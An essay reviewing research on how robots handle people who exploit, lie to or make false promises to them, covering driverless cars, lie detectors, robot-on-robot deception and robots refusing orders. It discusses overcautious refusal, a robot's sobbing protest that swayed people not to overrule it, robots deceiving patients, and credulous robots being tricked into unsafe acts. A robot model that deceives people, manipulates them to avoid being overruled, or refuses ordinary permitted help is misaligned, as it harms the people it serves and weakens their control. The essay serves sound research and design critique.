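Anticipating people made Trautman's robot safer, but in Sequential Chicken it only reduces the vehicle's delay. A vehicle that stops for everyone is less likely to hit them than one that sometimes keeps going. The model doesn't allow a complete stop, because two players who both stopped could wait forever and the calculation would never end. On a real street, a car that stops and stays put lets the pedestrian decide, which also stops the two from repeatedly trying to give way to each other.

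One defence of the threat is that human drivers make it all the time, by driving straight at a pedestrian or even speeding up. Another is that if driverless vehicles were too slow to be worth using, people might keep driving themselves and injure more pedestrians than the threat would. This is a serious argument, but it needs evidence that yielding makes the vehicles useless, and the evidence from the minibuses doesn't show that.

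In the example with a 100-second penalty for a crash, the car saves about one second per encounter and crashes once in 9,801 encounters. That is one collision for about every 2.7 hours of driving time saved, which no operator could defend. If the penalty is a million seconds, which is closer to how people value a real crash, the car refuses to yield only once in a million encounters. Collisions then almost never happen, but pedestrians couldn't tell this car from one that always stops, so it is hard to see why the threat would deter them from stepping in front of it.

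A threat also works only on people who notice it. A small child or a blind man who hasn't perceived the car bears the same risk as the prankster. And because the car has to choose at random, it is harder to predict for everyone who is trying to get out of its way.

Camara and Fox themselves call it unethical to program a vehicle to cause occasional crashes. They note that engineers have almost no precedent for systems that deliberately harm the public, and that a death caused this way might count as premeditated, and therefore as murder rather than manslaughter. They propose replacing the rare crash with a smaller, more frequent penalty. The vehicle could make pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by entering their personal space, which in the standard scheme extends to about 1.2 m.

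Moving close to people is much better than hitting them, but the vehicle may have misjudged how they will react. An old man who steps back in alarm could fall. Once people learn that the vehicle never touches anyone, they may also stop minding how close it comes.

### Asking, waiting and changing the street

A robot can ask people to move. *L2B* (2020) describes a robot that addresses nearby pedestrians to clear a path when the crowd is too dense to get through. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2021), in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, propose that a driverless car flash its high beams when a collision looks likely, then judge from the pedestrian's response whether they are aware of the danger. Somebody who keeps walking may not have seen the car, or may have decided that the car should avoid the collision. The model treats both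 cases alike, which is sensible because the car has to brake in both.

Changing the rules of the road can also remove the incentive to push in. In a second version of their game, Michieli and Badia fine cyclists and pedestrians who cross out of turn and take away their priority. Yielding then becomes the cyclist's best choice whatever the car does, so the car doesn't have to pose a threat, and its own best choice is still to stop if somebody crosses anyway. But the city has then taken priority from pedestrians for the convenience of vehicles, and the fine won't deter a child who runs out after a ball and doesn't know about it.

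Cities could instead give pedestrians priority on some streets. GlobalSpec reports that Adam Millard-Ball, who studies transport and planning, thinks cautious driverless cars could help make neighbourhoods more pedestrian-friendly. On those streets, a vehicle that keeps stopping for people on foot is working as intended, and drivers in a hurry can take another road.

Waiting is the simplest response, and the delay usually matters little for a minibus or a parcel robot. It would matter far more for a hospital robot carrying blood to an operating theatre, but the hospital could give that robot its own corridor or send a porter ahead to clear the way.

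## Robots that try to detect lies

The pedestrians who stepped in front of driverless minibuses exploited the fact that the vehicles would brake. People can also get around a robot by lying to it, so the argument for capability implies that robots need *deception detection*, the ability to judge from a person's behaviour, speech or context whether they are lying. Several research groups have tried to give robots this ability, mostly by measuring people's eyes and timing their answers.

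### Interviews with a robot detective

In *Can a Robot Catch You Lying?* (2019), Gonzalez-Billandon, Aroyo and colleagues staged witness interviews with two detectives, a human and the humanoid robot iCub. They recruited 28 people but excluded two from the analysis, one who knew the human detective and one who had been given the wrong role. Each participant watched two short films of robberies. They had to answer truthfully about one and lie about the other to protect the robber, who was supposedly a relative. The experimenters told them that their pay depended on how well they kept to each role. Each detective asked ten questions about each film, five yes-or-no and five open, such as what the suspect was wearing.

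The researchers assumed that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and that this effort widens the pupils and delays the answer. Participants wore glasses that recorded their eyes 100 times a second. When they lied, they took longer to answer on average, had wider pupils, and said less in reply to open questions. Their pupils were smaller overall with the robot than with the human, but lying changed their behaviour in much the same way with both.

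The researchers then trained a *random forest*, a program that builds many decision trees and uses the majority result. Each tree sorts answers into lies and truths through a series of simple tests, such as whether the delay exceeded a certain length. They used 80% of the participants for training and the rest for testing. Half the answers were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, while the program was right 69% of the time. It was right 63% of the time on 547 answers from an earlier study by the same group, which used different questions.

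In interviews conducted by the robot, a version of the program trained only on such interviews caught 44 of 50 lies (88%), but it also flagged 29 of 50 honest answers as lies. These rates are rough because the 100 answers came from only about five people. The number of false accusations was high partly because the researchers had tuned the program to miss as few lies as possible. They thought a missed lie could do more harm than a suspicion that somebody could check later.

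The experiment also needed a lot of human help. Somebody had to fit and calibrate the glasses, close the blinds to keep the light constant, and mark by hand where each answer began and ended. Software for marking the answers automatically had trouble with people who made a sound before they spoke. One use the researchers suggest is checking whether patients are taking their medication, which is close to the tablet case, but few elderly women would put on an eye tracker every evening.

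### One lie among six cards

iCub did better as a magician. Pasquali, Rea and colleagues (2020), in *Your eyes never lie*, had it play a card game in which it named the card that a player was lying about. A simple rule based on the player's pupils picked the right card 71.4% of the time, compared with 16.6% by chance. A random forest reached 83.3% on two measures, the share of lies it caught and the share of its accusations that were correct. In *Magic iCub* (Pasquali, Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues, 2021), the robot ran the whole game by itself and kept the players entertained.

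The robot had to find one lie among six cards, so chance was one in six. It could compare six statements that the same person made about similar things within minutes, and accuse only the one that stood out. The simple rule picked the wrong card 28.6% of the time. Each mistake accused one of five honest statements, so the rule flagged any given honest statement only about 6% of the time. A care robot would not know that exactly one of the next six things it hears will be false, and its wrong accusations could do harm, unlike those in a magic trick.

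Later work used more natural conditions. *Eye Movements as Indicators of Deception* (2025) describes two experiments. Participants deceived a computer in one, and in the other they deceived a person while wearing a tracker that let them move their heads freely. In the computer game, participants sometimes had to make an opponent guess the wrong card, and sometimes only had to keep a referee from guessing the right one. That distinction matters for a robot too, because a visitor can mislead it by leaving something out.

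It's also uncertain how much a robot can learn from research on people lying to each other. Iacob and Tapus (2019), in *The Impact of a Robot Game Partner When Studying Deception*, found that skin conductance, eye openness and head position differed significantly depending on whether people played a deceptive card game with a robot or a human. In the iCub interviews, people's eyes also behaved differently with the robot. A detector calibrated on conversations between people could therefore mistake unease about the robot for a lie.

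### What an alarm is worth

The interviews contained about as many lies as honest answers, but people who live with a robot would presumably tell it the truth most of the time. The *base rate* is how common lies are before anybody applies a test. The *false alarm rate* is the share of honest statements that a detector wrongly flags. If b is the base rate, h the share of lies that the detector catches and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

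hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose one statement in 50 is a lie, and the robot detects lies as well as iCub's program did in the robot interviews. Out of 5,000 statements, 100 are lies, and the robot catches 88 of them. It also flags 58% of the 4,900 honest statements, which is 2,842. Only 88 of its 2,930 alarms, or 3%, are correct, so an alarm raises the chance that a statement is a lie only from 2% to 3%.

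The table applies the formula to several tests of the iCub program.

| Test | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged | Correct alarms if half of statements are lies | Correct alarms if 1 in 50 is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people, both detectives | 82% | 44% | 65% | 4% |
| New people, robot detective only | 88% | 58% | 60% | 3% |
| Earlier study, both detectives | 68% | 42% | 62% | 3% |
| New answers from people the program had trained on | 71% | 24% | 74% | 6% |

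The last row is the most encouraging for a household robot, which could spend months learning how one person behaves, but even then 94% of its accusations would be false.

A stricter setting would produce fewer false alarms but miss more lies. Given a random lie and a random honest answer from the robot interviews, the program scores the lie as more suspicious 76% of the time. If its scores for lies and for honest answers form two bell curves of equal width, a setting strict enough to make half the alarms correct when one answer in 50 is a lie would catch only about one lie in 1,200. The program can't separate lies from honest answers well enough for any setting to work.

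Asking more questions would help only if the errors were independent. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.88/0.58, or about 1.5, so odds of 1 to 49 would become better than even only after ten alarms in a row. But somebody who always answers slowly could easily set off all ten while telling the truth.

Suppose the robot refuses to help whenever it suspects a lie, and people make ten requests a day. It would turn down nearly six honest requests a day and stop about one lie every six days. If the requests are for water or help getting to the toilet, this robot is far more dangerous than one that believes everybody.

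Refusing could still make sense if being fooled would be catastrophic. Let p be the chance that the person is lying, L the harm if the robot acts on a lie, and C the harm if it refuses an honest request. Refusing is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C. After an alarm, p is 3%, so L has to be more than 32 times C. Without an alarm, p is 0.6%, so L has to be more than about 170 times C. The detector therefore affects the decision only when L/C is between 32 and about 170. Below that range, the robot should help even after an alarm, and above it, the robot should never act on somebody's word alone.

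Gonzalez-Billandon's group intended a milder use, in which an alarm leads to a further check, and this is much safer than refusing. But the detector would flag 59% of all statements and still miss 12% of the lies, so the robot would skip only two checks in five. For anything as dangerous as a heart tablet, the robot might as well check every time.

### Familiar recordings and new people

Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues (2023), in *Deception detection with machine learning*, reviewed 81 studies of lie detection by computer and found accuracies from 51% to 100%, with 19 studies above 90%. People average about 54%. Researchers have few real-life recordings in which it is known who was lying, so they mostly rely on laboratory tasks and game shows. A program trained on these may learn signs of lying that apply only in the setting where they were recorded.

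Two systems from 2026 did worse in settings they had not trained on. Both use large AI models that process video and sound and are trained to describe suspicious behaviour before giving a verdict. Their developers tested them on a game show in which people tell false stories and on two collections of laboratory recordings. *DeceptionX* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) scored 61% to 70% when trained on other recordings from the same collection, but averaged 57% when trained on two collections and tested on the third. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored 61% to 73% on familiar collections and averaged 60% on new ones.

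Huang's group also trained and tested their system on editions of the television show *To Tell the Truth* from four countries. On the show, impostors claim somebody else's profession. Accuracy averaged about 63% within a country and 58% when the system trained in one country and judged people in another. Each true professional appears with two impostors, so two-thirds of the clips show somebody lying. On a test with the same mix, a program that called everybody a liar would be right 67% of the time, which is higher than either figure.

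General-purpose models without special training do no better. In Zhang's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was right 62% of the time on the game show and 53% and 52% of the time on the two sets of laboratory recordings. These figures depend on how researchers run the test. For OpenAI's older GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues measured 60%, 51% and 50% on the same three collections. Huang and colleagues, whose group shares several members with Zhang's, measured 66%, 57% and 54%.

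Researchers do not yet seem to have published such tests of the strongest models of late 2026. These models are far better than their predecessors at many other tasks, so they could score higher. But a short clip of a stranger's face may not contain enough information to tell whether the person is lying, however good the model is.

### Models that believe too much or too little

A lie detector can be biased toward judging statements honest or toward judging them dishonest. Humans have the first bias, called *truth bias*, and it usually serves them well, because if one statement in 50 is a lie, somebody who believes everything is right 98% of the time.

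Language models have often been too ready to judge statements honest, too. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. The models that answered directly judged 71% of the reviews honest on average, while those that reasoned step by step first judged 59% honest. But DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, judged 79% honest, more than the company's non-reasoning model did. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 74.5% of its verdicts correct when the question warned that the review might be deceptive and 67% when the question was neutral.

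At its best, o3 caught 75% of the fake reviews and flagged 26% of the genuine ones. If only one review in 50 were fake, about 6% of the reviews it flagged would be fake. Nobody knows whether it would do as well with speech. Fake reviews are also a poor test of how well it would judge a remark about a tablet, because a reader usually can't check whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel.

Other experiments produced the opposite bias. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) describes 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, already an old model by then, judged recordings of people. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, for statements about how people felt about their friends, where it leaned towards belief. When it watched interviews with people who might have cheated, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be cheats and liars.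 *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies it was right about 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths.

A detector with those rates is almost useless however common lying is, because it flags liars only slightly more often than honest people. Its accuracy looks acceptable only when many of the people it judges are lying. On a set of interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when Markowitz and Levine used a realistic share of liars.

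The same model was therefore too trusting in one setting and far too suspicious in another. An engineer would have to correct it differently for a chat about friends than for an accusation of cheating, because making it a little more sceptical everywhere wouldn't fix both errors. A care robot may hear both kinds of conversation in one afternoon.

### The searcher that nobody could fool

Detectors work badly, and a further objection is that a robot that pays attention to signals gives people something to fake. The evidence comes from experiments in which robots deceived other robots. In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin simulated hide-and-seek between two robots. One hid in one of three corridors, and the other had time to search only one. The hider could leave false tracks, sounds or heat signatures in another corridor. The searcher had some combination of a camera, a microphone and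 an infrared sensor, or no sensors.

A searcher without sensors had to guess, so the hider escaped about 66% of the time, as chance predicts. Searchers with even a single sensor lost significantly more often. The hider also escaped more often the more it knew about the searcher's sensors, from 78% of the time when it knew nothing about them to 95% when it knew all of them. At 95%, it was fooling nearly every searcher that had sensors. The searcher was chosen at random from eight types, one of which had no sensors, so a hider that fooled the other seven every time and escaped the sensorless one two-thirds of the time would have escaped in 96% of games.

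Quiet Babylon's *Your Lying Cheating Robot Heart* concluded that a searcher that cannot read signals is immune to deception. Wagner and Arkin's results support this, but their other searchers took every signal at face value. Wagner and Arkin did not test a searcher that reasoned about the hider and could suspect a planted signal.

A searcher that knew the tracks were always false could rule out one of the three corridors and find the hider half the time. A clever hider would respond by sometimes leaving true tracks. If the hider places its tracks at random, they carry no information, and no searcher can succeed more than one time in three. A searcher that ignores the tracks and picks a corridor at random will succeed one time in three, whatever the hider does. This is a worst-case bound, like the protective distance around a factory arm, so the searcher's designer doesn't need to know how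 cunning the hider is.

A robot that ignored everything people said would be immune to their lies, but it would also lose a great deal of useful information. If more than a third of all tracks were genuine, a searcher would do better by following them, and people are honest with a robot much more often than that. The tablet dispenser has this weakness, because nobody can tell it that the woman has already taken a tablet from another packet.

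Wagner and Arkin's work also shows that a robot can use the same model to recognise deception and to practise it. In a second experiment, they used two small wheeled robots and rows of coloured markers that the hider knocked over on its way to a hiding place. Each robot first drove to every hiding place ten times and recorded which markers stayed up, to learn how likely each pattern was for each place. The searcher used these probabilities to work out where the hider had gone, while the hider used its own set to choose a misleading pattern. One pattern pointed to the centre with a probability of 94%, so the hider could leave it to mislead the searcher before hiding on the left or right. The hider won 15 of 20 games, and lost the other five because it had knocked over the wrong markers or missed them.

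A care robot that can work out what a patient will believe could likewise get her to take a tablet by telling her something false. Wagner and Arkin's program has a robot deceive the other party when the robot's success depends heavily on what that party does and their interests conflict. A patient who refuses her medicine could meet both conditions. Wagner and Arkin suggest that robots may sometimes need to deceive panicking disaster victims or badly injured patients, but they also call this ability potentially unethical and want public discussion of the rules for it. A designer who adds a model of people's beliefs to protect a robot from liars should therefore also restrict what the robot may say.

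### Practised liars and honest people who look guilty

The iCub program measures effort, but some lies take little effort. A visitor who has rehearsed a story may tell it more smoothly than an honest person who is struggling to remember. Someone who knew how the robot worked could also pause before every answer so that the lies didn't stand out. Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues cite research showing that trained people can often beat a polygraph, which records pulse, breathing and sweat. Their own participants had no such training and only a few minutes to prepare.

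Skilled liars may also lie more often. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied recordings of Werewolf, a party game in which some players have to hide their role. When experienced players declared who they were, 52% of their statements were false, compared with 19% for beginners. GPT-4o correctly labelled only 28% of the true or false statements by beginners and 29% of those by experienced players, though it could also answer "neutral", so guessing would have been right less than half the time. A detector tested on beginners could therefore encounter more lies from skilled liars than its designers expected.

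People whose bodies or speech differ from those in the training data are the most likely to suffer from false alarms. The iCub participants were Italian speakers with an average age of about 25. Dementia, a stammer or an unfamiliar language can delay an answer, and some medicines and eye drops change the size of the pupils. An elderly patient could have several of these. Nobody like that took part, so the published error rates don't show how often the program would wrongly label such a person a liar. The drop in accuracy between countries in Huang's tests is another reason for concern, although it doesn't show which groups a detector would be least accurate for.

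The European Union's AI Act already restricts some of this technology. It bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also classes AI lie detectors for police and border authorities as high-risk, which brings stricter requirements. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which could well cover a robot that tries to detect lies from people's pupils. But the ban mentions only emotions, so it is less clear whether an employer could use such a robot to question staff. The ban would not protect the woman with the tablets from her own robot, because her home is neither a workplace nor a school for her.

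### Checking the claim

All of these detectors try to determine whether the speaker believes what they are saying, but the care robot needs to know whether the woman has taken her heart tablet. Lie detection doesn't catch honest mistakes. For example, a visitor who saw her swallow a vitamin pill and took it for the heart tablet will show no sign of lying when they say she has taken it.

People also mislead others without saying anything false. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 29,480 short clips from films and Werewolf games and sorted them by how the speaker handled the truth. In one clip, from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky truthfully tells Rawdon that she has something to sell but leaves out what it is and why it matters. The visitor could likewise say "she's had her tablet" and leave out that it was yesterday's.

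To label the clips, Bian's team used AI models that had access to the whole film or game and an independent source for the facts, such as the screenplay. The models had to establish what was true, what the speaker knew and what an honest answer would have included. Two people who checked 100 of the labels with the same evidence agreed with 86% of them. The systems being tested saw only the clip, which lasted at most 12 seconds, and did much worse. After training on thousands of examples, one of them labelled 53% of clips correctly but recognised only 16% of cases where somebody withheld part of the truth. The researchers don't expect every clip to be solvable, since the same few seconds can be honest in one story and misleading in another. They also note that research on investigative interviews puts more weight on comparing statements with evidence than on any universal sign of lying.

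A robot in a kitchen can often make that comparison. Suppose it counts the tablets left in the box and miscounts once in 100 times. If one visitor in 50 wrongly says that the woman has had her tablet, about two-thirds of the robot's alarms will be correct, compared with 3% for the iCub program. The count also catches honest mistakes, works equally well for people who stammer, and gives the nurse something she can verify. The robot has to be capable enough to find the box and recognise the tablets, but it doesn't need any insight into the visitor's mind.

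Physical evidence can be faked too, as the tracks in Wagner and Arkin's game were. A visitor who wanted to harm the woman could slip the tablet into a pocket before speaking. But this takes more planning than a lie, and it leaves a tablet that somebody might find. A locked dispenser that records each opening would make the deception even harder.

A robot can't directly check some claims. If the woman says she feels dizzy, for example, her pupils won't establish whether she is telling the truth. The robot can still help her to a chair and call the nurse, which wastes little time if she is pretending and could prevent a fall if she isn't.

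## Robots that refuse orders and the problem of false promises

A robot can count tablets to check a claim about something that has already happened, but it can't check a promise this way because the promised action is still in the future. If a visitor offers to sit with the woman while the robot goes to the pharmacy, the robot has to decide whether to leave before it can know whether the visitor will stay. Any robot that can refuse orders may face this problem, because people can answer a refusal with a promise.

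### Five checks before obeying

In linguistics, the *felicity conditions* of an order are the circumstances in which it makes sense for the listener to accept it. Somebody can understand a request perfectly well and still have good reason to turn it down. In *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) turned five such conditions into checks for a robot. Suppose somebody tells a care robot to take the woman into the garden:

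1. *Knowledge.* Does the robot know how? It needs a route to the garden and a way of supporting her as she walks.
2. *Physical ability.* Can it do this now, and can it normally? One of its arms may be broken, or it may never have been strong enough.
3. *Priority and timing.* Is it free at the moment? It may have a pan on the stove.
4. *Role.* Does the speaker's position oblige the robot to obey? An order from her daughter may count where one from a delivery driver does not.
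5. *Permissibility.* Would obeying break a rule, such as a ban on taking her outside when the path is icy?

Hardly anyone objects to a robot refusing on the first three grounds, since otherwise it would attempt things it can't do. Briggs, Williams and colleagues use two imaginary mishaps in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* to show why role and permissibility matter too. One robot follows a stranger down the street because the stranger asked. Another rips a board off the neighbour's fence because a builder asked for one more plank.

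Briggs and Scheutz combined role and permissibility in a single rule. If φ is what the speaker wants, then

obliged(φ) and not permitted(not φ) ⇒ goal(φ).

The robot adopts a goal if it has a duty to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. The duty comes from the speaker's role. A supervisor can order most things, but only an administrator can give certain orders. In the demonstration, the robot's permission to refuse came from one principle, that it may refuse anything that could possibly harm anyone, including itself.

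### A promise at the edge of a table

Briggs and Scheutz tried the program on a Nao, a 4.3 kg humanoid about 58 cm tall, standing on a desk. It sat down and stood up when a person told it to. When the person ordered it to walk forward, it started its walking routine, which switched on its sonar, and the sonar found no surface ahead. The robot replied that it could not go because there was no support. When the person repeated the order, the robot had already stored the fact that support was missing and could infer that walking might harm it, so it refused again and called the action unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot said okay, and at the next order it walked off the edge into the person's arms.

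The promise worked because the rule about edges allowed for exceptions. In simplified form, the rule was

edge ahead and no known exception ⇒ walking forward may harm the robot.

Once the person had promised to catch it, the robot no longer inferred any harm and had no grounds for refusing. It did not estimate how likely the person was to catch it, look up whether they had kept earlier promises or check that their hands were free. If the promise had been false, the robot would still have obeyed and fallen to the floor. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledged this two years later in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, where they called the robot credulous and wrote that a malicious person could have tricked it into walking off the table. According to *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), people can also trick newer robots that run on AI models into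 unsafe acts.

Even an honest promise may be impossible to keep. Most adults can catch a 4.3 kg robot, but nobody can safely catch an 80 kg humanoid. The rule doesn't depend on weight, so a full-size robot running the same program would accept the same promise from somebody standing underneath it.

People can also make a promise without speaking. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say “No”*, Scheutz imagines a child who pretends to play catch with a robot and then ducks, so the ball flies out an open window. If it lands on a busy street, a driver may swerve and crash. The child has said nothing false, and the robot has thrown a ball to someone who seemed ready to catch it.

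A robot that ignored every assurance would also make mistakes. In *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, Ackerman describes a second demonstration in which a person tells the robot to walk into a wall that its sensors wrongly detect as solid. The person knows it isn't. The main advantage of Briggs and Scheutz's design is that the robot explains its refusal, so the person can supply the missing fact, though the robot can't tell a useful correction from a trick.

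### Robots that remember how people treated them

Ackerman joked that he hoped the program would stop the robot from ever trusting that person again after a failed catch, which would be a crude form of conditional trust. Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026) describes a more gradual process that Sharmita Dey, a robotics researcher at ETH Zurich, and her colleagues proposed in *Science Robotics*. They say robots should learn with people and adapt to them over time. In the interview, Dey says that a robot's trust in somebody should grow out of their history together, so the robot must remember successes, failures and the person's preferences.

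This suits some machines very well. In *Redefining Robot Generalization Through Interactive Intelligence*, Dey (2025) had already objected that researchers treat robots as solitary decision-makers, although devices such as prostheses and exoskeletons have to coordinate with a person continually. A prosthetic leg takes thousands of steps with the same wearer, who has little reason to deceive it, whereas a care robot may encounter a particular visitor twice a year.

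The interview is less helpful on liars. Asked about bad actors, Dey suggests restricting access to some of the models that run such robots. Dey also wants people to supervise what robots learn. Neither measure would stop a visitor from lying to a robot in the kitchen. When something goes wrong between a person and a robot, Dey would first assume that the robot had misread the person, at least while such robots are new. That is fair to the person, but a robot that explained every broken promise this way would never come to trust a liar less.

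*Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that judges people by their record. A person placed a sticker in one of two positions, then told the robot, a Pepper humanoid, where to look for it. Some people always told the truth and others always lied. During six practice rounds with each person, the robot followed the advice every time and recorded the outcome. After that, it looked where the honest people pointed and in the other position when a liar pointed. A version that could not represent the difference between what people believed and what they said kept being deceived by the liars.

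This is a point in favour of capability, though the game was easy. With only two positions, someone who always lies is as informative as someone who is always honest. But if a known liar promises to catch the robot, the robot can stay where it is, but it doesn't learn who will catch it instead. The liars in the experiment also lied from the start, whereas someone who wants to exploit a robot would do better to be honest at first. In Vinanzi's system, trust in a known person turns into distrust only when bad experiences outnumber good ones, so after eight honest tips it would take nine false ones for the robot to distrust that person.

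### How much a good record is worth

A simple formula makes it easier to see how a patient liar could exploit a record. Estimate the chance that somebody will keep their next promise as

p = (kept promises + 1) / (all promises + 2).

The added numbers have the same effect as starting everybody with one kept promise and one broken one. A stranger therefore gets 1/2, and a single kept promise doesn't make anybody look perfectly reliable. If somebody keeps their first eight promises, p is 9/10, or 0.90. If they break the ninth, p falls only to 9/11, or about 0.82.

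As with a suspected lie, the decision also depends on the stakes. If B is the benefit when the person keeps the promise, including any harm that refusing would have caused, and L is the harm when they don't, relying on the promise pays on average only if

L / B < p / (1 − p) = (kept + 1) / (broken + 1).

At 0.90, the possible harm must be less than nine times the benefit.

| Record | Estimated chance of keeping the next promise | Harm must be less than |
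|---|---|---|
| No promises yet | 0.50 | 1 × the benefit |
| 8 kept, none broken | 0.90 | 9 × the benefit |
| 8 kept, 1 broken | 0.82 | 4.5 × the benefit |
| 98 kept, none broken | 0.99 | 99 × the benefit |
| 98 kept, 1 broken | 0.98 | 49.5 × the benefit |

The first betrayal changes the last column more sharply than the probabilities, halving the risk that the robot will accept. But the robot becomes more cautious only after the betrayal has happened. Suppose a visitor keeps eight small promises, such as closing a window, each worth one unit to the woman. The visitor then promises to stay with her while the robot goes out, which would benefit her by 100 units if the promise is kept and could harm her by 800 units if it is broken. The robot goes because the possible harm is only eight times the benefit. If the visitor was lying, she loses 800 units after gaining only 8 from the earlier promises.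 If anyone lets the visitor back in, keeping another nine small promises will bring the estimate back up to 0.90.

The formula fails here because it gives every promise the same chance of being kept, while a liar chooses which one to break. An engineer could count each broken promise as ten, which would cut the visitor's score after the betrayal to 0.45. But the same rule would give a score of about 0.65 to an honest, busy nurse who kept 95 promises out of 100, and it would not stop the first serious lie.

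A better correction is to count only earlier promises with similar stakes, so that a record of closing windows as promised doesn't count when someone promises to look after a patient. But people seldom make promises on which a life depends, so the robot would have almost no record for the cases that matter most, and nearly everybody would be back at 0.50.

The robot also has to match each person to the right record. Vinanzi's robot recognised people by their faces, so an error could have given a liar an honest person's record. That robot could at least check each tip afterwards by looking for the sticker, but a care robot may never find out whether a visitor really telephoned the doctor.

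### Strangers and social norms

People trust strangers all the time without knowing how they have behaved before. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2018) explains why, adopting a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects others to behave well. Societies prosper when their members cooperate, and cooperation requires trust. Social norms such as keeping promises discourage people from exploiting that trust. For example, drivers can pass each other at speed because nearly everyone keeps to the same side of the road.

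Kuipers uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what happens without trust. If two prisoners both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies against the other, that one goes free and the other serves four years. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so two purely selfish prisoners both testify and serve three years each. They can get the one-year sentences only if each trusts the other to stay silent.

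Kuipers is mostly concerned with people trusting robots, and wants robots to earn that trust by following society's norms. The argument does not fully apply to robots trusting people. Kuipers notes that if driverless cars share the same ethical knowledge, the behaviour of one is evidence about all the others. People share no such program, so one visitor's honesty is much weaker evidence about the next. Vinanzi's robot nevertheless based its first impression of a stranger on how other people had treated it, giving extra weight to surprising betrayals. It could therefore distrust an honest newcomer because someone else had lied to it.

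Norms also work partly because people who break them can lose friends, jobs or their liberty. Somebody who breaks a promise to a robot may lose nothing, and the pranksters who stopped driverless minibuses apparently lost nothing either. When a care robot trusts a visitor, the woman it cares for is the one at risk, and she may not even know about the promise. People are entitled to take risks with their own safety that they have no right to take with hers.

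Making the speaker legally responsible would give them something to lose. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) treats machines as tools that extend a person's will. On this view, a person should be able to make a machine break a norm if they understand that it will do so and accept liability. This seems reasonable when somebody orders their own robot off their own table. It works badly for the visitor, because accepting liability is itself a promise, which the visitor may be unable or unwilling to keep. Compensation also can't undo a serious injury to the woman.

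### Never stepping off the edge

A limited robot would stop at every edge, no matter who told it to continue. It would need the same sonar as Briggs and Scheutz's robot, but it would make no exception when someone promised to catch it. This would protect it from both false promises and sincere promises that the person then failed to keep.

When the Nao refuses, the inconvenience is small, because somebody can pick it up and put it on the floor. Suppose this takes ten seconds, while repairing a broken robot takes eight hours of work. The harm is then 2,880 times the benefit. According to the formula, the robot should accept a promise only from somebody who has kept at least 2,880 promises without breaking one. In practice, it would never accept one, so conditional trust leads to the same behaviour as the fixed rule, which doesn't require the robot to recognise anyone or keep a record.

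Fixed rules do worse when refusing an order is dangerous. Briggs, Williams and colleagues rewrote Asimov's "Runaround" so that the robot enters the toxic gas as soon as its keepers explain that their lives may depend on it. An absolute ban on entering the gas would have protected the robot but risked two people's lives. Kuipers argues that rules always have exceptions and unintended consequences, and wants robots to learn from individual cases as well.

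A designer can let a robot make exceptions without always taking a person's word. The owner can reasonably accept the risk when an order could damage only the robot, but when it could injure a person, the robot could require evidence it can check. For example, it could ask the visitor to sit beside the woman before it left. It could then go only as far as the next room and come back if the visitor got up. The visitor could still do harm, but much less than during a trip to the pharmacy. The robot would need to see who is in the chair, which is far easier than judging whether the visitor is sincere.

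### When the refusal is the mistake

Briggs and Scheutz's principle lets a robot refuse an order whenever harm is possible. Taken literally, this covers nearly everything a care robot does, because even helping a frail woman stand could end in a fall. The demonstrations avoided this problem because the robot had information about very few hazards. A robot that had more of this information would refuse more often under the same principle, and might leave her in bed all day. A care robot needs to compare the risk of helping with the harm of not helping, but the principle doesn't include that comparison.

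People may not overrule a robot that refuses wrongly. In another experiment that Briggs and Scheutz describe in *Scientific American*, volunteers told a Nao to knock down three towers of aluminium cans. When the robot protested that it had worked hard on the red tower and then made a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 people left that tower standing. In the group whose robot didn't protest, everyone ordered it to knock the tower down. Only cans were at stake, and a hidden human operator was controlling the robot. If such a protest can sway about half the volunteers, a patient who depends on a robot could easily stop asking for help that it should have given. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adds that people may see a robot that disobeys as having more status and power than one that always complies.

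The way a robot refuses can reduce the harm from its mistakes. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor who tells a robot to lift a crate above its rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse and say it is worried, or refuse and offer to bring a dolly. The dolly gets the crate moved even if the robot was too cautious about the weight. Tone matters too. Briggs and colleagues showed 58 people videos of a robot turning down improper requests, and viewers found the robot clearly less likeable when it scolded somebody for a minor one, which was asking for a hint in a board game. A robot that may be wrong should therefore refuse politely and suggest an alternative.

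### Whose order counts

Checking the speaker's role would stop some tricks that don't involve a false promise. Briggs and Scheutz imagine a woman who dozes off on a park bench beside her care robot. A prankster orders the robot to fetch a pizza, and it leaves her there alone. A robot that took orders only from her and her carers would have stayed.

The same check can also cause a wrongful refusal. Briggs, Williams and colleagues describe a care-home resident who asks a robot for help in her room while it is supposed to stay in the common area. They count following her as a mistake. That judgment is sensible if she wants a cushion, but not if she has found her roommate on the floor. The robot could call a member of staff in either case without working out why she needs help.

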